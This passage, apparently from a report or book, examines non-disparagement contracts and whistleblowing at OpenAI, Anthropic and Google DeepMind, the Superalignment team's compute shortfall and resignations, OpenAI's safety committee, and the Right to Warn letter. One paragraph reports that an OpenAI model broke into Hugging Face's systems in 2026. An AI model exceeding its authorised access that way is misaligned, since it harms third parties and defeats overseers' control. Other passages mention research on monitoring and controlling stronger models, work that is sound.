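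The contract also discouraged people from saying they had been released from it. One former employee wanted to acknowledge his release, but noticed that OpenAI had lifted only the ban on criticism. The ban on mentioning the agreement still applied, so he thought he couldn't say he had been released. He wrote to the company's human resources department for permission and spoke only after receiving it. He admitted that he may have been unusually cautious, but others could easily have had the same worry and kept quiet.

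Former staff compared their emails and found that the wording differed:

- Some emails stated that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce the Agreement".
- The employee who had written for permission, who had worked there in 2017, got an email that released him from the bans on criticism and on poaching staff, and from nothing else.
- A former employee now at METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, got a release from the same two bans in the exit agreement. For other documents there was only a statement that OpenAI didn't intend to enforce them.

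These differences could matter in court. A release ends an obligation, whereas a company that doesn't intend to enforce one can change its mind. The former employee at METR also noted that the original agreement required both parties to sign any change, so it was unclear what legal force an email from one of them had. A judge would probably be reluctant to punish someone who had relied on such an email, and OpenAI would look terrible if it sued. Even so, the emails that released people outright come closer to a binding change than those that only described the company's intentions. The new departure papers are only a policy change, so OpenAI could put the clause back for people who leave in future.

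The best evidence that the release was general came from Piper's own contacts. About half a dozen former employees who had spoken to her before 23 May later told her that OpenAI had released them, and they had nothing obvious in common that would have made the company favour them. Many others said the same. She knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and received no email, apart from people with mutual agreements. People who had signed earlier didn't reliably get an email, but those she knew of could get a release by asking. She might not have heard from someone who was still bound and afraid to write to her, but she had offered people a private way to reach her, and it would have been foolish for OpenAI to risk secretly excluding people after promising a general release.

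### Undisclosed agreements

*Non-Disparagement Canaries* was mainly about people who had moved to jobs where the public relied on their judgement of AI companies. Its list of possible signers included staff of the government AI safety institutes in the United States and Britain. If one of them had promised never to criticise OpenAI and couldn't disclose the promise, nobody could tell whether her silence reflected her honest assessment of the company.

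The post proposed a remedy borrowed from telecommunications. American intelligence agencies sometimes order a company to hand over customers' data and forbid it to reveal the order. Some companies therefore publish a notice that they have never received one, and delete the notice if they do, so that readers can guess what happened. Former OpenAI staff could similarly state that they were under no ban. If two of three former colleagues did so, people would notice the third's silence. Several people on the list did come forward, and some turned out never to have signed.

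Hilton doubted that the agreements had done as much harm as this implied. Officials and safety testers already have good reason not to attack individual companies, because they would look partisan. He suspected that many of them had forgotten the clause or were willing to ignore it, and thought it unfair to accuse anyone of a breach of trust without evidence that the contract had changed what that person said. The reply was that such evidence could hardly exist, because outsiders can't tell whether someone is silent out of obligation or has nothing to say. Hilton's point is a fair defence of the individuals, but it doesn't help OpenAI much. He himself thought it highly inappropriate for a company building this technology to have used such agreements so widely.

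The former employee at METR thought other pressures did more to keep people quiet. Confidentiality agreements still cover anything a researcher learned on the job. Companies can also retaliate informally, for example by cooperating less on research or making life harder for her friends who still work there. Many researchers also prefer to be neutral experts. On this view, OpenAI's release removed an outrageous threat without making most former staff much more outspoken.

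### Anthropic

The row at OpenAI led people to ask about other companies. In the summer of 2024, a user of the online forum LessWrong claimed that Anthropic had also asked some employees to sign non-disparagement agreements that they couldn't disclose. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied there in July.

McCandlish wrote that Anthropic had never tied non-disparagement agreements to vested equity. It had put non-disparagement terms in its standard severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States, and had been removing them since 1 June. He said that anyone who had signed such an agreement was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against people who raised safety concerns. He regretted that some earlier agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could disclose them. A former employee replied that his own agreement had clearly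 forbidden him to mention it, and that Anthropic had since released him.

Anthropic's clause did less harm than OpenAI's, because a person who rejected it lost at most a severance payment. But Anthropic's remedy was narrower. OpenAI told most former staff that they could criticise it about anything, while Anthropic's general promise covered only safety concerns. Someone who had signed and wanted to complain about how Anthropic treated its staff would still have had to ask for a release.

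If McCandlish's dates are right, Anthropic began changing its contracts a little over a week after OpenAI's reversal and before anyone had publicly accused it. No Anthropic employee is known to have campaigned against the clause by then. Executives had most likely seen what happened to OpenAI and wanted to avoid the same, although McCandlish said that the terms conflicted with Anthropic's mission. The forum claim probably prompted the public statement and the permission to speak, which came only afterwards.

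### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

More than two years later, some of Google DeepMind's staff in Britain found that their contracts barred them from criticising Google for life. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist, had signed a confidentiality agreement containing the clause in 2024. He says he raised it in a formal protected disclosure in September 2026 and that nothing changed. He resigned in early October over Google's military work.

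Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, resigned later that month, mainly over Google's growing involvement with the American and Israeli militaries. She told the BBC that the company's work made her "ashamed" to belong to it, according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*. In her interview, which appeared on 21 October, she criticised Google despite saying that in principle she could never do so as long as she lived. Kirsch posted the text of his clause on the same day and complained that it made no exception for protected disclosures.

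Current staff in Britain checked their contracts, and some found the same wording. International Business Times' *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that dozens joined a discussion on an internal messaging platform, where some posted an emoji that read "1984", after George Orwell's novel. On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who had left. On 3 November a spokesperson said that Google had "recently" updated its terms for new hires to remove the part that applied after they left.

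Google therefore made two policy changes, neither of them binding. Existing contracts still contained the clause in early November, and Google could withdraw the executive's promise, which was made in an internal message. For new hires, Google lifted the ban only for the period after they leave the company. NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* reports that employees wanted the clause deleted from existing contracts as well.

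British law already limits such clauses. Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any term in a worker's contract to the extent that it would stop her from making a protected disclosure. Protected disclosures include reports of danger to health or safety, so a researcher in Britain might be protected if she reports a danger that breaks no law. California's general whistleblower statute wouldn't protect her in that case. The British conditions for protection are stricter if she goes to a newspaper than if she goes to her employer.

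The statute would help Kirsch more than Liguori. Kirsch argued that current AI models weren't robust enough for classified military use and that Google had little ability to see how the military used them, and a court might treat that as a warning of danger. Liguori's shame at her employer's choice of customers is an opinion about ethics, and section 43J would probably let Google enforce the clause against it. An employee told the press that if Google couldn't enforce the clause, its only purpose was "to basically intimidate people". That is a little too strong, since Google could have tried to punish plenty of criticism that the statute doesn't protect.

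### Did staff cause the changes?

The timing of OpenAI's reversal strongly suggests that pressure caused it, because the company had used the exit papers for years and gave them up within six days. The change also met critics' demands, except that it exempted mutual agreements and did not address share sales.

Other explanations are harder to rule out. Altman and Kwon both said the company noticed the problem before the press did. If so, OpenAI might have changed the wording for future leavers anyway. Kwon's "month ago" would put the discovery in mid-April, around the time Kokotajlo left, so even a quiet correction may have begun with someone's refusal to sign. But neither man mentioned an earlier plan to release the hundreds of people who had already signed. Altman's apology didn't offer a general release either, and one came only with the second report. Publicity, particularly the leaked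 documents, probably accounts for most of the change.

Fear of legal trouble may also have contributed. The terms looked hard to defend in court, and lawyers for whistleblowers complained to the US securities regulator that OpenAI's agreements broke the regulator's rules. That complaint became public only in July, after the release, so it can't have added to the public pressure in May. OpenAI said it made the change because the old language didn't reflect its values. Most companies in its position would say the same, so this explanation tells us little.

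Exposing the exit papers took both former staff and a journalist. Former employees supplied the documents, and Kokotajlo put his name to the story. Piper compared the papers with the executives' statements and found the executives' signatures. Current employees then gave OpenAI a strong reason to act quickly. Most safety disputes worry a small group, but the exit papers threatened the savings of everyone at the company who held equity, including people with no interest in AI risk. In terms of the bargaining inequality, the expected loss of staff rose sharply over a clause that OpenAI said it had never used.

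Google faced less pressure than OpenAI. Its shares are publicly traded, nobody reported that it had threatened anyone's equity over the clause, and the staff who objected were a few dozen people in one country. This may be why Google conceded less, although two weeks is also a short time for a company of its size to rewrite existing contracts. Google's promise not to enforce the clause still suggests that Liguori and Kirsch had an effect, because it came nine days after they spoke and addressed their complaint.

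### The private complaint and the public one

Kirsch objected to the same clause at the same company first privately and then in public, which makes his experience nearly a natural experiment. By his account, the private objection achieved nothing in September, while the public one brought a promise from an executive in October.

The comparison has weaknesses. Kirsch was an employee when he made the first complaint and a former employee when he made the second. Liguori spoke on the same day, and their resignations were part of a larger dispute about military work that the press was already covering. Google has not said when it "recently" changed the terms for new hires, and it could have done so because of his disclosure without telling him. Successful private complaints also tend to leave no public record, so a list of famous cases will make internal complaints look less effective than they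 are. The former OpenAI employee who asked to mention his agreement got permission by email, and outsiders know about it only because he chose to tell them.

The private complaints failed where the public ones worked because they didn't reach other employees. Kirsch had told Google about a clause that Google itself had written. His colleagues didn't hear of his complaint and had no reason to reread contracts they had signed years before. After the BBC interview they did reread them, and Google then had to deal with dozens of annoyed employees instead of one.

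OpenAI's exit papers kept people apart even more effectively. Each leaver dealt with the company alone, had a week to decide, and couldn't learn from earlier leavers because the contract forbade them to mention it. When one man resisted, OpenAI could leave the system as it was and send him a different threat. It didn't have to justify the first threat to him, and it could reasonably expect that nobody else would compare the two letters.

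## The Superalignment resignations and what they changed

OpenAI gave up very little by dropping the exit terms. Its dispute with the Superalignment team, whose two leaders resigned in the same week that the exit contracts came to light, was over computing power, which was expensive. OpenAI had publicly promised the team this computing power, but it needed the same chips to train and run its products.

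### The promise of July 2023

Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever announced OpenAI's Superalignment team in *Introducing Superalignment* on 5 July 2023. Sutskever was a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist. Leike ran its alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend.

They argued that existing methods would fail for AI systems much smarter than people, because those methods rely on people judging what a model does. They planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human researcher, then run it at vast scale to work out how to control smarter systems. To check this approach, they would deliberately train badly behaved models and see whether their tests caught the bad behavior. They hoped to solve the core technical problems within four years.

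This plan needed a great deal of computing power, and OpenAI dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Leike called 20% "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023).

But a person familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that OpenAI never told the team how it would calculate the 20%, and gave three possible readings. To compare them, suppose that OpenAI's chips in July 2023 could supply 100 units of computing power a year.

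| Reading of the pledge | Units in each of the first three years | Units in the fourth year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% every year | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 1% or 2% a year, then the rest | 1 or 2 | 17 or 14 | 20 |

The most generous reading gives the team four times as much computing power as the others. "Secured to date" tied the promise to the chips OpenAI had in 2023, so the team's share would shrink as the company bought more. If OpenAI's capacity grew fivefold from 100 units, 5 units a year would be only 1% of it. OpenAI could also have counted other teams' work towards the total, because it had dedicated the computing power to the problem rather than to the team and expected "many teams to contribute".

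### What the team received

About six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team got its computing power through the ordinary budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra chips between budgets, but OpenAI's leaders routinely turned the team down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

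Almost two years later, a New Yorker investigation found that the team had received roughly 1% to 2% of the company's computing power, on its oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew's summary. OpenAI might have come close to the narrowest readings of its pledge if that is a share of a fast-growing total, but Kahn's sources measured the shortfall against the 2023 total and still found it large. OpenAI would also have had little reason to refuse the team's requests for extra chips if it meant to honour the pledge.

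The sources disagreed about when the team's shortage of computing power started. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman and OpenAI's staff forced the board to reinstate Altman. They thought Sutskever was the only member of the team with enough influence to get it computing power. Another source said the shortage had existed from the beginning. If the five are right, the team suffered partly because Sutskever had lost a power struggle. But if OpenAI had given the team lower priority than its products from the start, as the other source's account implies, a different advocate would not have helped much.

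The team still produced some research, including a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one. According to one of Kahn's sources, the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

### Three departures

William Saunders, a member of the team, resigned on 15 February 2024. He announced it on the forum LessWrong, where he described some of his work but not his reasons for leaving. When someone asked why he had quit, he replied "no comment". Others left that spring, including Kokotajlo and Cullen O'Keefe, who both worked on AI governance. Kahn counted at least six safety researchers from several teams who left in the months around the two leaders' resignations.

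Sutskever announced his departure on 14 May. He had not returned to work since Altman's reinstatement, according to Kahn's sources, but his farewell message contained no complaint. He called OpenAI's trajectory "nothing short of miraculous" and expected it to build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial", Hetzner (2024) reported. If he had a mutual non-disparagement agreement, as Piper believed, it would have kept him from saying much against the company, but it probably wouldn't have required him to praise it.

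Leike resigned within hours of Sutskever's announcement, and his last day was Thursday 16 May. On Friday he explained his decision in a series of posts on X. He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time, and they had "finally reached a breaking point", according to the text in the Milwaukee Independent.

He thought OpenAI should put much more of its effort into preparing for the next generations of models, including work on security, monitoring, preparedness, safety, resistance to attacks, superalignment, confidentiality and the effects on society. He considered these problems hard and was concerned that "we aren't on a trajectory to get there", Silicon Republic reported. He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Over the past years, he wrote, "safety culture and processes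 have taken a backseat to shiny products".

Leike wanted OpenAI to become "a safety-first AGI company". He ended by urging the remaining employees to "act with the gravitas appropriate for what you're doing" and saying he was counting on them to change the culture (Goldman, 2024).

Only one of Leike's complaints, the shortage of computing power, was easy for an outsider to check. He didn't mention the 20% pledge or ask OpenAI to do anything by a particular date. His most quoted complaint was about culture, and a company can agree that its culture should improve without committing to anything.

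### The replies and the end of the team

Altman publicly agreed with Leike on the day of Leike's posts. He said he was "super appreciative" of Leike's work and sad to see him go, and added that "he's right we have a lot more to do", according to the copy in *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*. He also promised a longer post.

That post came on Saturday 18 May from Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. They said they were writing in light of the questions Leike's departure had raised, so his resignation clearly caused the statement. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) draws the same conclusion. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI needed to "keep elevating" its safety work, with rigorous testing and "a very tight feedback loop", and that it would continue safety research "targeting different timescales". They didn't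 mention the 20%.

This too was an endorsement, but Altman and Brockman also politely disagreed with Leike, stressing what the company could learn by testing actual models. Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* takes this to mean that the best way to make AI safe is to test products during development, rather than to anticipate a hypothetical future system of the kind Leike's team existed to prepare for.

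OpenAI had meanwhile dissolved the team and told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was moving them to other parts of the company. On the grading scale this is a policy change, but in the opposite direction to the one the team's leaders had wanted. It also made it harder to check whether OpenAI was keeping its pledge of computing power, because there was no longer a single team whose members could compare what they received with what OpenAI had promised.

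Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, suggested that folding the Superalignment researchers into the wider research group might help, while granting that critics had good reason to be sceptical. Safety researchers who work beside the people training a model can catch problems earlier than a separate team can. This helps with current models, but it helps less with a problem that the company doesn't expect to face for several years, because researchers who share a manager with the people training the next model will probably end up working on that model.

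### The Safety and Security Committee

On 28 May, 11 days after Leike's posts, OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee to advise it on safety decisions. The company named four directors, including Altman, to lead the committee and five staff, including the heads of its safety and alignment work, as members (OpenAI, 2024). The committee had 90 days to review the company's safeguards and make recommendations to the full board.

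The new committee reviewed the company's procedures, while the old team had done research on systems that didn't yet exist. *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) is therefore not quite right to describe Altman as leading a new team with the same charge as the old one. The committee was also a weak check on the chief executive, because he helped to lead it and it could only make recommendations. It counts as a policy change, though not one that Leike had asked for.

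It is hard to say how much the resignations influenced OpenAI's decision to set up the committee. The timing fits, but by then OpenAI was also facing a dispute over its exit contracts. In announcing the committee, OpenAI gave a different context, saying it had recently begun training its next frontier model. The resignations most likely affected when OpenAI set up the committee, and perhaps whether it did so at all, but its leaders chose a form that required them to give up little.

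On 16 September 2024, the Safety and Security Committee became an independent committee of the board, chaired by Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Altman was no longer a member, as Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*. Together with the full board, the committee could now delay a model's release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

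This was still only a policy change, but a more valuable one, because delaying a launch can cost a company a lot of money. Its main weakness was that OpenAI's leaders would brief the committee on their own safety tests. Directors who meet occasionally can't easily tell when a briefing leaves something out unless staff are willing to tell them.

The power became binding in October 2025, for reasons that had little to do with the resignations. OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose), and the attorneys general of Delaware and California had to decide whether to object. The Delaware office had opened its review in October 2024 in response to news of the plan, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Both offices obtained written commitments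 about the committee in return for not objecting.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) confirms the authority that the board gave the committee in September 2024. The committee can require safeguards or stop a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Kolter may not sit on the board of the for-profit company. A San Francisco court settles any dispute, and neither side can end the agreement alone. One gap is that OpenAI need only give the attorney general advance notice of important changes to the committee's authority. He would presumably object to a serious weakening, but the clause doesn't explicitly let him block it.

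Former staff had some part in this result. Page Hedley, who used to work at OpenAI, helped organise letters under the name Not For Private Gain that urged the attorneys general to block the restructuring. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) calls the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the original plan, though still contrary to the company's charitable mission. Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the non-profit's control was "illusory", since nobody had ever seen it impose its values on the business.

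In September 2026 OpenAI held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported. That decision does not fully answer him, because the company's managers could have made it without the committee. Better evidence of the committee's power would be a case in which it stopped a release the managers wanted.

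### Later safety teams at OpenAI

Staff continued to leave OpenAI through 2024. Kokotajlo estimated in Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) that nearly half of the staff who worked on the long-term risks of AGI had left by August. Two of the five staff members on the original Safety and Security Committee, John Schulman and Lilian Weng, had left by the end of the year. Miles Brundage, who led a team on readiness for AGI, left in October, and OpenAI disbanded that team too.

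In September 2024, OpenAI created a "mission alignment" team under Joshua Achiam. Gizmodo describes it as apparently the successor to the Superalignment team, but its work was different. The new team promoted OpenAI's mission to staff and the public, and it had only seven members when the company disbanded it in early 2026, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Achiam became "chief futurist" and left that summer.

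In July 2026 OpenAI put Mia Glaese, a research executive, in charge of its safety teams as vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left after the reorganisation. The Next Web noted that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research lead. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the company was training models much faster and releasing them more often, so the demands on safety were growing.

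The arguments for and against were much the same as in 2024. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit* points out that a safety team brought in at the end finds many decisions already made, but an independent team can act as a counterweight to people whose job is to make models more capable. Chen's explanation gives some reason to worry. Safety staff have less time to object when release cycles get shorter, and it matters most then whether their manager is also responsible for the release.

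OpenAI kept doing safety research after the Superalignment team ended, and Korbak and his colleagues were still studying how to monitor its models two years later. But the company seems unable to keep a separate group with its own leader and a long-term task. Some of the departures may also have had ordinary causes. Several business executives left in the same summer, before an expected stock-market listing, and a source in Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) said people saw the exits as an overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders.

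### Where the leavers went

Leike joined Anthropic before the end of May 2024 to continue the same research, including the attempt to automate alignment work. Of the three, his is the clearest case of safety work continuing after a resignation. The project lost its team of about 25 and whatever remained of the 20% pledge, but gained an employer more willing to support it. People who care about AI safety in general may count the move as a gain. It was a loss for anyone trying to change OpenAI, although losing a senior researcher to a direct competitor might make a company treat the next one better.

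Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence, which aims to build the kind of system that his old team wanted to make controllable. *OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026), a history on a personal blog, calls the company's name an implicit rebuke of OpenAI. Weng went to Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by Murati, and Schulman followed in early 2025. Murati was one of the executives who had refused the Superalignment team's requests, so it is hard to see these moves as a continuation of that team's work.

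O'Keefe became director of research at LawAI, which published the guide to whistleblower legislation. Saunders later testified before a Senate committee.

### Did OpenAI lose its critics or gain public ones?

Hirschman worried that the most demanding people would leave first, and this seems to fit OpenAI well. A few months after the resignations, the company had lost a large share of its long-term safety staff, including people who might have objected to later decisions. Some of those who stayed had less standing. None of the safety researchers who spoke out in 2026 had been both a co-founder and a board member, as Sutskever had.

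The critics who left in May 2024 had already lost most of their influence. Sutskever lost his when Altman returned in November 2023, six months before Sutskever resigned. Leike's lack of influence was clear from OpenAI's refusals of his team's requests for more chips, which would probably have continued if he had stayed. OpenAI lost skilled researchers and a team whose members could hold it to its pledge, but it probably did not lose anyone who was still winning arguments there.

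New critics also appeared after the Superalignment team disbanded. By autumn 2026, more than two years later, hundreds of employees had signed the Pacing the Frontier petition. A company that keeps hiring safety researchers will keep hiring people who may object, unless it learns to screen them out.

Leike's posts appeared on a Friday, and by Tuesday five people had confirmed his account of the computing shortage to Kahn. They spoke anonymously, some because they feared for their jobs and some because of the exit contracts. Leike's public complaint probably made it easier for a reporter to know what to ask and for colleagues to confirm it. The departures also changed how outsiders saw the fight of November 2023. Lawfare argued that people could at first have read the fight as pure corporate politics, but that this was harder to believe once safety staff had left saying they had lost trust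 in the same leaders.

The OpenAI Files, a report published by two watchdog groups in June 2025, drew on insider accounts to question the company's commitment to safety (Fortune, 2025). Robinson's complaint of a broken culture in 2026 resembles Leike's, but he could have reached the same view from his own work, without Leike's example.

The three departures support the case for speaking publicly. Saunders left without giving a reason and Sutskever left with praise, and neither forced OpenAI to answer a criticism. Leike criticized the company publicly and got a reply from the chief executive the same day and a joint statement the next. His openness doesn't fully explain that response, because he was a senior figure and spoke on the day the exit contracts became news. None of this produced the computing power that OpenAI had promised the team.

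OpenAI eventually devoted substantial computing power to one item on Leike's list, monitoring. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026, after its model had broken into Hugging Face's systems, the company began to rewrite its safety rules and adopted new monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20%. The match with the old pledge is a coincidence, since the pledge was for a fifth of the company's chips to go to research on superintelligence, and the overhead comes from monitoring models as they run. But after an accident, OpenAI gave up a large amount of computing power for safety, which it had refused to do, in another form, when its own safety team asked.

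## The Right to Warn letter and its four demands

On 4 June 2024, twelve days after OpenAI released most of its former staff from their non-disparagement clauses, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The dispute over exit contracts had concerned how OpenAI treated former staff, but the signatories wanted every company building advanced AI to accept criticism from current staff too, and in some cases to let them publish confidential evidence of danger.

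### Who signed

Eleven of the 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. Five former employees gave their names: Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Jacob Hilton, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. Two other former employees signed anonymously, as did all four current employees. The other two signatories were Ramana Kumar, who had left Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there and had earlier worked at Anthropic. Nanda was the only current employee of either company to sign under his own name.

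Anonymous complaints are easier to dismiss, as Near and Miceli predicted, but the named signatories partly made up for this, since a reader who trusted Kokotajlo or Nanda could reasonably believe that the anonymous colleagues existed. The letter also had endorsements from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research underlies most of today's AI, and from Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook.

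The organisers have said little about how the group formed. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's case history, *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, cites a press report that Kokotajlo and Ziegler organised the letter together. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, approached Kokotajlo after Vox reported on the exit contracts, and represented the group without charge. He compared a right to warn to the fire alarms in schools.

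### The gap they described

The signatories began with the serious risks of advanced AI, possibly including human extinction, which the companies had already acknowledged. They then pointed out that the companies knew far more than anyone else about what their systems could do and how well the safeguards worked, but had only weak duties to share this with governments and none to share it with the public. The companies also had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and the signatories doubted that unusual corporate structures, such as a non-profit parent, would be enough to restrain them.

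Employees were left to raise concerns themselves, but their confidentiality agreements let them do so only with the companies that might be ignoring those concerns. Whistleblower law offered little help because many of the dangers that worried the signatories involved nothing illegal.

One of the signatories, William Saunders, later gave a good example when he told a US Senate subcommittee that OpenAI's internal security had been weak for long periods (*Written Testimony of William Saunders*, 2024). He said that he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed the access controls and stolen the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. Outsiders could not see this, and it is not obvious that it broke any law. An engineer who described the weakness to a reporter at the time would probably have broken her confidentiality agreement.

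The signatories overstated how much their confidentiality agreements restricted them. They wrote that the agreements blocked them from voicing their concerns, but they voiced those concerns in the open letter itself. The agreements stopped them only from publishing their evidence, though a company can easily dismiss a warning that lacks evidence.

### What they asked for

The signatories first asked companies not to make or enforce any agreement that forbids criticism over "risk-related concerns", and not to punish such criticism by interfering with a person's vested economic benefits. This demand was narrower than what OpenAI had granted in May, because it didn't cover a former employee who complained about pay or a manager's behavior. It was wider in that it made no exception for mutual agreements and would stop a company from excluding a critic from a share sale, as well as from cancelling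 her equity.

They also wanted a "verifiably anonymous" way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. Employees should be able to check that the company can't identify who sent a report, rather than having to trust its promise not to look. Each recipient has a weakness that the others might cover. A board can stop a launch but may side with the chief executive, a regulator may have legal powers but too little technical knowledge, and an independent organisation may understand the problem but be unable to order anyone to fix it.

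Under the demand for a culture of open criticism, staff could raise concerns about the company's technology in public, as well as with its board, regulators, or an independent organization, provided they protected trade secrets and other intellectual property. A researcher could write in a newspaper that her employer tests its models too hastily, but she could not publish its training method.

The last demand, which went furthest, was that companies not retaliate against current or former employees who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. The signatories accepted that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily, and that employees should first use an adequate anonymous process once their company has one. Until then, they said, employees should stay free to go to the public.

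Suppose tests show that a new model gives useful help to someone trying to make a dangerous virus, and managers decide to release it anyway. A researcher could take the results straight to a newspaper if the company had no proper channel for such concerns. Otherwise, she would have to report them to the board, the regulator and the independent organisation, and could go public only if that failed. Companies therefore have a reason to build a good channel, which gives them a chance to fix the problem before the press hears of it.

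The signatories didn't say who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed, or how long an employee must wait before going public. An employer could fairly worry that everyone who loses an argument will conclude the process failed. The European Union's whistleblower law addresses part of this problem. It protects people who go public if they have already made a report and nobody took appropriate action within the legal deadlines, or if they reasonably believe that the danger is imminent or that reporting to the authorities would expose them to retaliation. But it covers breaches of EU law, so it doesn't protect someone who warns of a danger that no rule forbids.

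In terms of the bargaining inequality, a company loses much more by conceding some of the demands than others. It loses almost nothing by dropping a clause that it says it never enforced, and it can buy a hotline from a supplier. If its staff can give confidential documents such as test results to a newspaper, it may lose a launch or face a lawsuit. Companies would probably concede the demands in roughly that order.

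### The first replies

In reply, OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". She pointed to an anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, and to the board's Safety and Security Committee. Both predated the letter. The hotline had been open since April, according to AIWI, and OpenAI had set up the committee a week before the letter. Held didn't accept or reject any of the four demands.

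Google did not respond to journalists. Ziegler told CNN that outsiders found it hard to judge how seriously OpenAI took its safety commitments, given the commercial pressure to move quickly.

None of the named signatories is known to have suffered for signing. Nanda stayed at Google DeepMind, where he leads a team that studies the inner workings of AI models, and Saunders and Ziegler later joined Anthropic. This is weak evidence that AI companies tolerate such criticism, because Nanda is a well-known researcher whom Google would not want to lose, and the others no longer worked for the company they had criticised most. The experience of the four anonymous OpenAI employees would be better evidence, but their identities are not public.

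### What the companies have put in writing

OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, saying it had long had one. In January 2026 it replaced the three-page text with 13 pages. The new version (OpenAI, 2026) treats "AI Safety Concerns" as a separate category, which includes unsafe model behaviour and weak safeguards against misuse. Employees don't need to show that anyone broke a law. They can use the Integrity Line without giving their names, and the compliance team can reply through it. OpenAI says it has no access to data that would identify them.

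This meets much of the demand for an anonymous channel, but OpenAI controls what happens next. The compliance team consults experts and may pass the concern to senior leaders or to the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says the review is meant to ensure that the right people decide with enough information, and does not regard it as a formal investigation. If a researcher reports that a model's safeguards are too weak, and the team finds that the responsible executive saw the test results and chose to go ahead, the team can close the case. OpenAI also sets deadlines for handling misconduct, such as an update within 30 days, but none for safety concerns.

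OpenAI employees may report to any government authority without telling the company first. But OpenAI lists media leaks among its examples of misconduct, which it expects staff to report. So if a researcher tried every other channel and then gave a newspaper confidential test results, as the signatories proposed, OpenAI would expect her colleagues to report her. The policy mentions protection for public disclosure only in an appendix on the European Union, where the law requires it.

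AIWI had reviewed the old policy and sent OpenAI 13 recommendations. AIWI judged in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) that the new version at least partly met eight of them. It found no right of appeal, no separate procedure for complaints about senior leaders, and nothing to show that a court would enforce the promise not to retaliate. It still considered the policy the most comprehensive that any frontier AI company had published.

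In December 2025, Anthropic published a whistleblowing policy that covers only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules on the safeguards that more dangerous models need. Staff can report anonymously through an outside supplier's system. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then Jared Kaplan, or to the company's president if they concern him. Employees with other complaints had to rely on separate policies, which Anthropic had not published.

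AIWI had been campaigning for such publication since July 2025, with more than 35 signatories, including Kokotajlo and Russell. AIWI argues in *AI Companies* that nobody can judge an internal system without reading its rules. It asks companies to publish the whole policy first, and then figures on how many reports they receive, what happened to them and whether the people who made them kept their jobs. When the campaign began, only OpenAI had published its whole policy. No company has published the figures, though Anthropic has promised to monitor how well its system works.

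Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that one AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign. AIWI declined to name the company. Meta and Google's parent company didn't answer Transformer's questions about whether they would publish. By June 2026, neither had published, and neither had xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

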